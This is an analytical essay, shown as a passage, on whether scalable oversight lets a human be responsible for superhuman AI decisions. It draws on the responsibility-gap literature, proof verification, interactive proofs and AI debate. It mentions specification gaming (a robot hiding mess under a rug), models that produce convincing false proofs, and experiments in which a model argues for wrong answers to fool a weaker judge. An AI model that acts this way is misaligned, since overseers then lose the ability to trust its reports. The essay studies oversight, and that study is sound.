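# Can scalable oversight let humans understand and answer for superhuman AI decisions?

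## What must a person understand to be responsible for an AI's decision?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods by which a weaker overseer, usually with AI help, supervises a more capable AI system. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which addressed the fairly modest problem of how to supervise a great deal of machine behaviour with a small amount of careful human judgment. For example, the trainers of an office-cleaning robot want it to satisfy a user who spends a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The trainers therefore rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns from such a signal can score well on it and still serve the user badly, for instance by hiding the mess under a rug.

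The user in that story can tell a clean office from a dirty one if she has the time. Later writers use the term more widely. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, extends it to systems that surpass human expertise, where more time may not help. The main techniques are debate, iterated amplification, task decomposition, AI-assisted evaluation and weak-to-strong training. All of them rely on a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, to judge the work of a system that is better at the task than the judge.

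Here, a decision counts as superhuman if no available human could have reached it, or could check it unaided, in the time there is. Suppose a scalable oversight technique leads a person to accept such a decision. She may understand it, she may only have good grounds for accepting it, or she may have neither and have simply approved it. In which of these cases, if any, is she responsible for harm the decision causes?

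Suppose an engineer maintains the software a hospital uses to order and dose medicines. An AI system has rewritten a large part of it, about 40,000 lines, and she must approve or reject the change by tomorrow evening. Reading it all would take her weeks, and parts of it use methods nobody on her team has the skill to follow. The automated tests pass, and she approves the change. A month later, a fault in it leads to a patient getting the wrong dose. Is she morally responsible for that, and if she isn't, is anyone?

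### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that an AI system causes and for which no human meets the conditions of moral responsibility.

His argument starts from the claim that a person is responsible for an action only if she controls it, meaning that she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has this control, because it describes what the machine will do and so lets the operator use it predictably. A householder who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because people don't expect a candle to explode when they use it.

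This arrangement fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses that record to steer. If it drives into a hole, the operator sent no command that took it there, and the programmer can argue that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Similarly, an adaptive elevator might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Its manufacturer could perhaps prove that the algorithm will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

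A human expert cannot always verify a machine's output and take responsibility for it, because some machines are built for situations in which no expert is available. Matthias makes this point in a footnote about a program that identifies lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. If every machine could have a controlling expert, he argues, nobody would need the machine. Most of the difficulty with superhuman decisions is likewise that no human expert matches the machine. Scalable oversight is a bet that the person who checks a decision does not need to be as expert as the machine that made it.

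The argument for the gap is weak, though, where it moves from "nobody could predict this behaviour" to "nobody is responsible for it", because people are often responsible for what they could not predict. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose own theory follows, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot foresee the result but cannot blame the coin for it. Matthias concedes that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate point, when it looks more like the main one. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that any gap they do create need not be a problem.

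The engineer's case also differs from Matthias's because his machines go on learning after they leave the factory, while the forty thousand lines of code she has to judge are fixed. The new software's behavior follows entirely from that code and the inputs it receives, so if she could read and follow the code, she could work out what it would do with a given prescription. If there is a responsibility gap here, it comes from the code's length and difficulty.

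### Guidance control

The most developed proposal for preventing such gaps is meaningful human control, the kind of control over a system that keeps humans morally responsible for what it does. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Diplomats at the United Nations took it up the following year, but there is still no agreed definition. A person whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on is "in the loop" but lacks meaningful control, because they control nothing of moral importance. An engineer who clicks "approve" because the tests are green is in nearly the same position.

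Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to give a philosophical account of "meaningful human control". They drew it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of guidance control, which explains how people are responsible for their everyday actions.

In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains guidance control with two cars. The first driver steers right and could have steered left. The second also steers right, and his car responds normally, but a hidden defect in the steering would have made it veer right if he had tried to go any other way. He therefore lacks what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to make the car go elsewhere. Yet he guides the car to the right just as the first driver does, and it seems fair to hold him responsible for going right. On this view, responsibility requires guidance control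 but not regulative control.

Guidance control has two parts. First, the way the agent actually comes to act, which Fischer calls the mechanism, must respond to reasons. It does if, with the mechanism held fixed, the agent would recognise good reasons to act otherwise, including moral ones, and would act on them in a suitable range of situations. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, does not meet this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the agent's own. Secret brain stimulation could make a person respond very well to reasons, but her conduct still wouldn't be hers.

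An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which is a matter of what she believes. She must see that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may have moral reactions toward her because of those effects, and she must base both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. These conditions don't require her to know how the mechanism works inside, just as people own their deliberations without knowing any neuroscience.

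### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so they turn both parts of guidance control into conditions on such systems. Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, as does the test for it, which is how a system would respond if things were different. A program might sort photographs of wolves and huskies without an error, but only because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Despite its perfect record, it would label a husky in snow a wolf, because it was tracking the snow rather than the animal. A system under meaningful human control has to pass this kind of test for both the facts and the moral reasons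 of the people concerned. If there were children at the target, a weapon system would have to detect them, and if their presence changed what its commander had reason to do, its behaviour would have to change too.

The reasons can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, not only the operator's. They can also be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is plainly culpable. For the hospital software, tracking means that the code would have been different if the people responsible for dosing had had different reasons, such as a stricter limit for children. The AI that wrote the code may be responsive in this way, but the condition also requires the responsiveness to hold "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody has to be able to show it.

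The ownership half of guidance control becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers use tracing to explain how a person can be responsible for something he did while unable to control it. The usual example is a drunk driver. He cannot respond properly to reasons when he crashes, so he would not be responsible if only that moment counted. But he chose to drink earlier, knowing that he would drive and might then cause a serious accident, and his responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

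To be responsible, the driver had to know only what drunk driving can lead to. He did not have to foresee where or when he would crash, or which pedestrian he would hit. Tracing therefore requires knowing much less than Matthias's "particular facts", which makes it promising for AI.

In the driver's case, one person makes both the early choice and the later mistake. With an autonomous system there may be dozens of people and several machines in between, and so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for at least one human, somewhere in the system's design history or its use, who satisfies two clauses:

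- (a) this person "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system is capable of and what its use may bring about in the world;
- (b) this person also understands, or is in the position to understand, that other people may have "legitimate moral reactions" toward them, given what the system does and their own part in it.

The clauses clearly derive from guidance control, but they differ from it in two ways. Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to see that her decisions have effects. Clause (a) also requires her to understand the system's capabilities, which is a demand about the mechanism itself. The requirement that the agent's views rest on her evidence, however, has no clause of its own. It may be implied, since it is hard to see how anyone could understand a system's capabilities without evidence. But when nobody can check a decision directly, most of what people can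 argue about is the quality of the evidence.

The same person must satisfy both clauses at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know their machine's limits well but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that the decisions are theirs but overrate the machine. Each has only half of what is needed, which leaves a responsibility gap. The same gap could easily arise at the hospital. The AI company's researchers know where their model tends to fail but assume that customers review its code, and the engineer knows that her name is on the approval but overrates the model.

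Being "in the position to understand" is a weaker requirement than understanding. If only actual understanding counted, an engineer could escape responsibility by not reading the documentation. But the phrase doesn't limit how much time or help a person may need. Somebody with a year and a team of specialists could probably come to understand the forty thousand lines, but nobody could by tomorrow evening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves ask for more in military practice, where they want commanders to "have a sound understanding" of what their weapons can and cannot do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, keep the weaker wording but use the example of a thermometer to set a minimum. Someone who has no idea that mercury expands or contracts is not in a position to understand one.

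The phrase also leaves open whether the person can have help. If a person can be in the position to understand something because an AI is available to explain it or find its flaws, then a good enough scalable oversight technique might put the engineer in that position by tomorrow evening.

### Each decision, the system, or the procedure

In the position to understand *what*, though? At least three answers are available, and they ask for very different things.

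One answer is that the person must understand each decision. The engineer must then understand why this change is right, or at least what it does and why it does it that way. Matthias's requirement that an agent know the particular facts of her action favors this answer, as does the usual idea of code review, in which approving a change implies having read it. Superhuman decisions make this requirement hard to meet almost by definition, because no available person can check them in time without help. A person could meet it, if at all, only with such help.

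The second answer, which clause (a) literally gives, is that the person must understand the system. The engineer need not follow every line as long as she knows what the AI can do, where it goes wrong and what its use may bring about. That is already a lot to know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that battlespace, how much supervision the mission requires, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well the operators have trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can in practice assess all this just because official procedures tell them to.

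Superhuman ability makes a system's limits even harder to learn, because people learn them from failures they can recognise. A user can see that an office is still dirty, but when code is beyond a team's skill, the team can't tell a subtle mistake from success.

On the system reading, clause (a) must require knowledge more specific than "it can fail" but less detailed than a line-by-line grasp, and its text doesn't say how specific. If general knowledge like the drunk driver's were enough, the engineer would need to know only that AI systems make mistakes in code and that mistakes in dosing software can injure patients. Practically anyone would meet that condition, so it would do little to identify who is responsible. General knowledge was enough in the driver's case because driving drunk is reckless for anyone who has it. The engineer's approval of the change, however, may have been reasonable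 given what she knew. That depends on how good her grounds were for trusting this system with this kind of work, which general knowledge doesn't settle.

The remaining answer is that the person must understand the procedure that checks the decision. An oversight protocol is a fixed set of rules by which AI systems and humans produce a verdict on an AI's output. The engineer must know what kinds of fault the protocol that passed the change catches, how often it lets a bad change through, and what kinds of code it has been tried on. This departs only moderately from the wording of clause (a), because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators and their interfaces as part of the system and hold that users have a duty to check the system they rely on.

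This is the most hopeful reading for superhuman decisions, since a procedure can be much simpler than the decisions that pass through it. But measuring how often a protocol errs requires cases with known answers, which are scarce for superhuman decisions. The engineer would have to rely on results from easier code and hope that they carry over. Some of the protocol's parts may also be AI systems that she understands no better than the one that wrote the change. And because an error rate is an average, she might have an excellent guarantee about the procedure, like the elevator manufacturer's proof about long-run waiting times, and still have nothing to say about the patient who got the wrong dose.

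### Opacity, understanding, warrant and vouching

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) asks how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

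Because the definition names an agent and a time, it lets us distinguish the opacity of the code in the hospital case from the opacity of the computation that produced it. The code is opaque to the engineer tonight but may not be to a team of specialists next year. Humphreys says that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them, and the same is surely true of a large AI model. Even reading all of the code would not make the AI's computation any less opaque.

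Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are "epistemically relevant". If they are large chunks of the process, there are few of them, and a scientist may know them all well enough for the process not to be opaque. If they are single additions of numbers, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. (The system reading of clause (a) is similarly unclear about how detailed the knowledge must be.) Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, a tool that made the outcome easier to understand would reduce opacity, even if humans still couldn't know most of the steps.

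An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies Humphreys's notion to present-day AI. In its version, the output is known to be desirable or true, but the "decision-maker or responsible agent" cannot survey the steps in a timely manner. The engineer is worse off because she also doesn't know whether the output is good.

Opacity does not by itself rule out knowledge. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disagreed over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Beisbart lists several who think opaque simulations can produce knowledge. If they are right, the engineer might have good grounds to believe something without understanding it.

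Understanding, warrant and vouching are different things. Understanding is a grasp of why something is so, and a person shows it by explaining the thing, applying it to new cases and saying what would change it, though what understanding consists in is disputed. Warrant is good grounds for accepting a claim, which a person can have without understanding why the claim is true. Vouching is staking one's standing on a decision and accepting that others are entitled to hold one to account for it. If a protocol with a strong record on similar code passed the change, the engineer may have warrant and still be unable to say why the new dosing routine is correct. If she approves it because it is late and the tests are green, she vouches for it with very little understanding or warrant. Clause (a) requires understanding of the system, which an engineer could have while having poor warrant for this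 particular change. Clause (b) is close to vouching but falls short of it, since a person can know that others will hold her to account without accepting that they are entitled to. Whether they are entitled to even when she is not at fault is a question about answerability, the duty to give others reasons for what happened and to respond to it.

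## How can anyone vouch for a proof that nobody can read through?

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have had to decide whether to accept proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Computer scientists have worked out how a weak checker can test the claims of a far more capable party. Both groups have an easier task than the hospital engineer, because a mathematical claim is exact and either true or false. If people can safely accept any superhuman decisions without following the reasoning, proofs should be among them.

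### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in the smallest such map. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. The smallest map needing a fifth colour could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists. A reader can follow this outline in a few minutes, but the computer's part took more than a thousand hours, and nobody has repeated it by hand.

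Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that accepting this proof changes what mathematical knowledge is. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see for herself that it holds. Nobody can survey the computer's part. Our reasons for believing it include what experience has taught us about circuits and programs, so we know the theorem partly in the way we know results in physics.

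Tymoczko illustrated this with Martian mathematicians who revere a colleague called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then starts announcing theorems whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. The Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. He held that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, and is better only because we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

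Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof and isn't part of what makes it one, so the computer changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that the empirical element wasn't new, since anyone who relies on a long hand calculation believes from experience that whoever did it was careful. Both replies are probably right about what a proof is, but a person who accepts the theorem still depends on a process that could have failed and that she hasn't checked.

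Tyler Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, denied that this dependence makes the knowledge empirical. Someone working through a long proof relies on her memory to preserve what she has already worked out, but "my memory is reliable" isn't one of the proof's premises. Burge thought that when we learn from other people, we are similarly entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless we have grounds for doubt, and he extended this entitlement to computers. On this view, a person could know the four-colour theorem a priori through a machine, even though she needs her eyes to read the output.

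Burge's entitlement lapses once there are grounds for doubt, and today's AI systems give plenty, because they also produce fluent proofs of false statements. An AI resembles Simon more than Appel and Haken's computer did. Their program carried out a procedure that people had designed and understood, whereas nobody can follow the computation that leads a large model to a proof. So an overseer needs evidence that the AI is reliable, as Tymoczko thought. Whether the resulting knowledge counts as empirical matters less for her purposes, since Tymoczko and Burge agree that she can be warranted in believing the theorem without surveying its proof.

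### What the referees of the Kepler conjecture could not do

People don't always vouch for a result, even when they have good reason to believe it. The Kepler conjecture holds that no way of packing equal balls fills more space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack fruit, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which he did with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

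The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

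The 99 percent figure was the impression of a dozen experts who had checked a great deal of the proof and found nothing seriously wrong, rather than a measurement. They still would not vouch for the whole proof, although they had checked it more thoroughly than anyone will ever check the engineer's forty thousand lines.

In 2003, Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project to rewrite the proof so that a machine could check every step. He and about twenty collaborators finished in 2014.

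### Trusting a small checker

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A proof checker confirms this for every line. Every check depends on a part of the program called the kernel, which can be very small. HOL Light, one of the two systems the Flyspeck team used, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines of code.

This helps because nobody then has to trust whatever found the proof. A faulty search program or a dishonest AI can at worst produce a list with a bad line in it, and the kernel rejects the list. People have to trust a few hundred lines of code that many others have read, and the compiler and computer that run them, instead of three gigabytes of programs and data. Anyone who suspects the computer can run the check on another one. Georges Gonthier checked a proof of the four-colour theorem this way in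 2005, using a proof assistant called Coq. Such checking is a favourable case for computational reliabilism, the view that a computation deserves trust if a reliable process produced it.

The method works even for very long proofs. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be painted red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The number of ways to paint 7,825 numbers has more than 2,300 digits, so they split the problem into about a million smaller ones, which a supercomputer worked on for two days with 800 processor cores. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and a separate, much simpler program confirmed it.

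Reading those 200 terabytes would not help anyone understand the result, because they mostly record dead ends. There is no known explanation for why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number. The justification for the result is about as strong as mathematics offers, but it gives us almost no understanding of why the result is true.

A kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one the mathematicians had in mind. Mistakes here are easy to make. In the standard library of Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians now use widely, any number divided by zero equals zero. This convention is harmless for those who know about it, but a careless statement that contains a division can turn out to be provable only because of it. Similarly, if the assumptions of a theorem contradict each other, a checker will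 accept a proof of any conclusion.

This is the specification problem, and for a good theorem it is usually manageable. The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture is short, though its proof is enormous, and a mathematician who knows the formal language can read the statement and the definitions it relies on. She can then vouch that the statement means what people have meant by the conjecture, and that a trustworthy kernel accepted a proof of it.

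### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A company can now produce long proofs in bulk. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its next model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean. Using the same model for the manuscripts and the formal proofs doesn't weaken the check, because Lean's kernel applies the same test whoever wrote the proof.

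In a far larger release on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results that OpenAI considered significant. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, which seems to be a way of publishing them without fully vouching for them.

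Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers and revised fourteen more. A sign error in one of the three had invalidated an argument and, with it, a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The three withdrawals reflect only what somebody had found by the next day, so the error rate across all 722 could be higher.

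Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half. People will have to check those by reading them, which is proving difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told the same magazine that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

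OpenAI announced three further results on October 26. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain puzzles must take to solve. OpenAI published it with a Lean version, and Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists will examine it, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not released that proof, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains, and a committee of five physicists who "would like to be convinced that it is correct" will decide what to do with it. For now, everybody outside the committee has to take the proof on trust.

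Even a Lean proof may not verify the argument that people read. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. This took 88 hours, plus another 17 to formalise and verify the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the code needs five because it sums a different series. At another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

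They explain how this can happen with a school-level example. It is true that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but they gave a chatbot a bad proof of this, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could go on believing the wrong factorisation.

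Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. They argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a person checking one particular translation. The theorem itself looks safe. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

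The damage is to understanding. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the equations break down is studying an argument that no checker has accepted. The engineer could easily end up in the same situation. If a tool certifies the new dosing code and the AI also writes a readable account of why the code is right, she might have excellent reason to trust the code and still not understand it, because the account describes something else.

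### Convincing a weaker party by answering questions

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced another way to check what one cannot follow. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who can ask randomly chosen questions. The protocol is complete if the verifier usually accepts a true claim that the prover defends honestly. It is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

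A standard example uses graphs, which are dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots turns one into the other. Giving one such relabelling is enough to show that two graphs are isomorphic. The direct way to show that they are not is to rule out every relabelling, and for twenty dots there are about 2.4 quintillion. Better methods exist, but no known method is fast for all graphs.

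Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a protocol for this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell her which graph she started from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one she shuffled. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, but however she shuffles them, only the pair contains triangles. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds, and a less than one in a million chance of getting through twenty.

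This depends on the verifier keeping her coin toss secret and shuffling properly. One in a million is the chance that a false claim passes, not the chance that a claim that has passed is false. If a prover makes only false claims, every claim the verifier accepts from it will be false, though she will accept very few.

### Conviction without insight

After twenty rounds the verifier is practically certain that the graphs differ, and she has no idea why. The prover has only ever told her the results of her own coin tosses. Computer scientists call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. (The graph protocol has this property only if she follows the rules. If she sent a graph of her own choosing, the answer might tell her something new.)

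Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also gave a protocol, again using maps, that protects the prover against a verifier who cheats. Some maps need only three colours, and it can be very hard to find out which. Suppose the prover claims to have coloured a map with 100 borders using three colours. In each round it swaps the three colours around at random and covers every country with a lid. The verifier picks a border and lifts the lids on its two sides. She sees two different colours, but she learns nothing about the colouring as a whole because the prover swaps the colours afresh each time.

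If no such colouring exists, at least one border is faulty, and she has at least a 1 percent chance of picking it. A cheat therefore has up to a 99 percent chance of surviving each round, and she needs 1,375 rounds to bring the chance of surviving them all below one in a million. Because so many other problems can be recast as map colouring, the three showed that anything with a reasonably short checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided secure encryption is possible. In principle, a mathematician could convince a journal that she has a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without revealing a line of it.

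The same feature means the transcript convinces nobody but the verifier. She could have written all of it herself, since she knew what she would ask and what an honest answer would look like. The engineer could vouch for the claim, but if a patient's family asked why she had accepted the decision, she would have no proof to show them. They would have to take her word that she had asked her questions at random and got the right answers.

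### When the human checker makes mistakes

The verifier in these protocols is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces it with a fallible human. An AI defends a fixed claim. The person chooses something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The claim is rejected if any check fails or the rounds run out.

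The person checking a claim keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a botched check, so its chance of passing is at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each time the claim passes a check, she divides the score by this number. If she is willing to accept a false claim 5 percent of the time, she accepts the claim when the score reaches 20.

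Their first theorem guarantees that she then has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the AI does, even if it adapts its answers along the way. The same kind of reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding twenty dollars.

The second theorem concerns true claims, which can also fail to be accepted. In every round, the AI has to give an adequate answer and the person has to check it properly. Multiplying the chances that both happen in each round, over all the rounds she needs, gives the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim.

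The two guarantees conflict, because adding checks makes it less likely that a false claim is accepted but more likely that a true one is rejected because of somebody's mistake. Suppose that each check catches a false claim half the time and that the person carries out 90 percent of her checks correctly. A false claim then has at most a 55 percent chance of passing each check, and the score reaches 20 after six passes. But even if the AI answers perfectly, she has only about a 53 percent chance of carrying out all six checks correctly.

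Zhang and his co-authors work through the example of a conference schedule. An AI claims that its schedule of ten sessions has no conflicts, and the organiser lists the 100 requirements about speakers and rooms that must hold for this to be true. She then picks one at random to check. She might pick the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, look them up, and find that Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 while her panel starts at 10:15. But if this is the only conflict in the schedule, a random pick has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it.

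With 90 percent reliable checking and a 5 percent limit on false acceptance, she needs 332 passed checks. If she draws only a fifth of her questions at random and chooses the rest based on the conversation, she needs 1,663. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all 1,663 is effectively zero. Going through the 100 requirements once would work far better.

Random checks work much better when any error in the claim shows up in a large share of them. For example, a reviewer can test whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly by combining the columns at random and seeing whether both sides still agree. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human reliability, five such checks meet a 5 percent limit on false acceptance and a 10 percent limit on false rejection. Four checks accept too many wrong answers, and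 six reject too many correct ones. Multiplying the tables out in full misses the false acceptance limit, but it would meet both limits if that task were only moderately easier than the example assumes. Whether splitting a review into small checks helps therefore depends on facts about human reviewers that nobody has measured.

Zhang and his co-authors did not measure them either. No human took part in their simulations, in which one language model answered multiple-choice questions and another challenged it. On graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers from the stronger Sonnet 4.6, and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases, or in 18 when Sonnet was also told that Haiku was a smaller model.

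On the much harder questions of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair of models could still partly tell them apart, accepting 74 percent of correct answers and 37 percent of wrong ones. These results don't test the theorems, because the verifying model did not draw its checks at random or keep a score. But they do suggest that questioning a more capable system helps only while the questioner knows enough to check the answers.

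### Decisions without a specification

The engineer could use quite a lot of this if she can write down exactly what the code must do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its formal specification requires. Their proof was some 200,000 lines long, which is why few people have done the same for ordinary software. If an AI can write such proofs, the engineer could ask for one showing that the new code never orders more than the pharmacist's limit for a patient's weight. She would have to read only that rule, not the forty thousand lines of code or the proof.

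But "the patient gets the right dose" is not a formal statement, and any list of rules that stands in for it can leave something out. Suppose the new code reads a weight recorded in pounds as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, then gets the dose for someone more than twice her weight. If the code also calculates the dose limit from the same wrong weight, the dose is within the limit and the proof is valid. The cleaning robot that hid the mess under a rug likewise satisfied its specification, because no dirt was visible on the floor.

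Interactive checks have the same problem. The organiser's guarantee depends on a complete list of requirements, so that every possible conflict breaks at least one of them. If the engineer's list doesn't mention units, then q is 1 for this fault, so each pass divides the score by 1 and a thousand passed checks leave it unchanged. Zhang and his co-authors exclude "contested judgments" from their guarantees, as well as claims about "how a program behaves on every input". The engineer's case involves both. The acceptable dose for a frail patient, for example, is partly a matter of judgment.

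She can still use some of the verifiers' methods, such as choosing her questions at random, so that the AI cannot prepare for them, and deciding in advance how much evidence she needs. But without a specification she cannot calculate, as they can, how often a false claim would pass. She would have to estimate it by running the protocol on cases where somebody already knows the answer. Debate, which theorists treat as a proof system with two opposing provers, at least gives her a second AI with a reason to point out what her list has missed.

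## How is debate between AIs meant to let a weaker judge decide correctly?

In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It works as follows:

1. Both AIs receive the same question.
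2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI told her the most useful true things.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

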